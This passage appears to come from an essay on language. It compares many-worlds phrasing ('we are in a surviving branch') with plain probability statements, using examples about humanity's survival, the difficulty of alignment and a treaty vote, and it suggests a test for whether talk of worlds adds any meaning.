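| "We are in a surviving branch." | "I am confident that humanity will survive." | "Humanity survives in nearly all the branches, by weight, that divide from today." |
| "I work for worlds where alignment is moderately hard." | "My project would help most if alignment is moderately hard, which I think is 30 percent likely." | No good equivalent, because the difficulty is probably the same in every branch. |
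| "There's a timeline where the treaty failed." | "Before the vote, I thought the treaty might fail." | "The treaty failed in some branches that split from ours before the vote." |

The third sentence is the most misleading. People alive today have many branches ahead of them, so they are not yet in a surviving branch or a doomed one. Survivors in 2100 could use the phrase literally, as long as they meant only that humanity had lasted until then. The last sentence can also be about reruns. The speaker could then say, "If we reran the week before the vote with small changes, the treaty would often fail."

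Speakers who are unsure what they mean can ask whether they would take the sentence back if an experiment refuted many-worlds. If they would not, they can probably make the same point without mentioning worlds.
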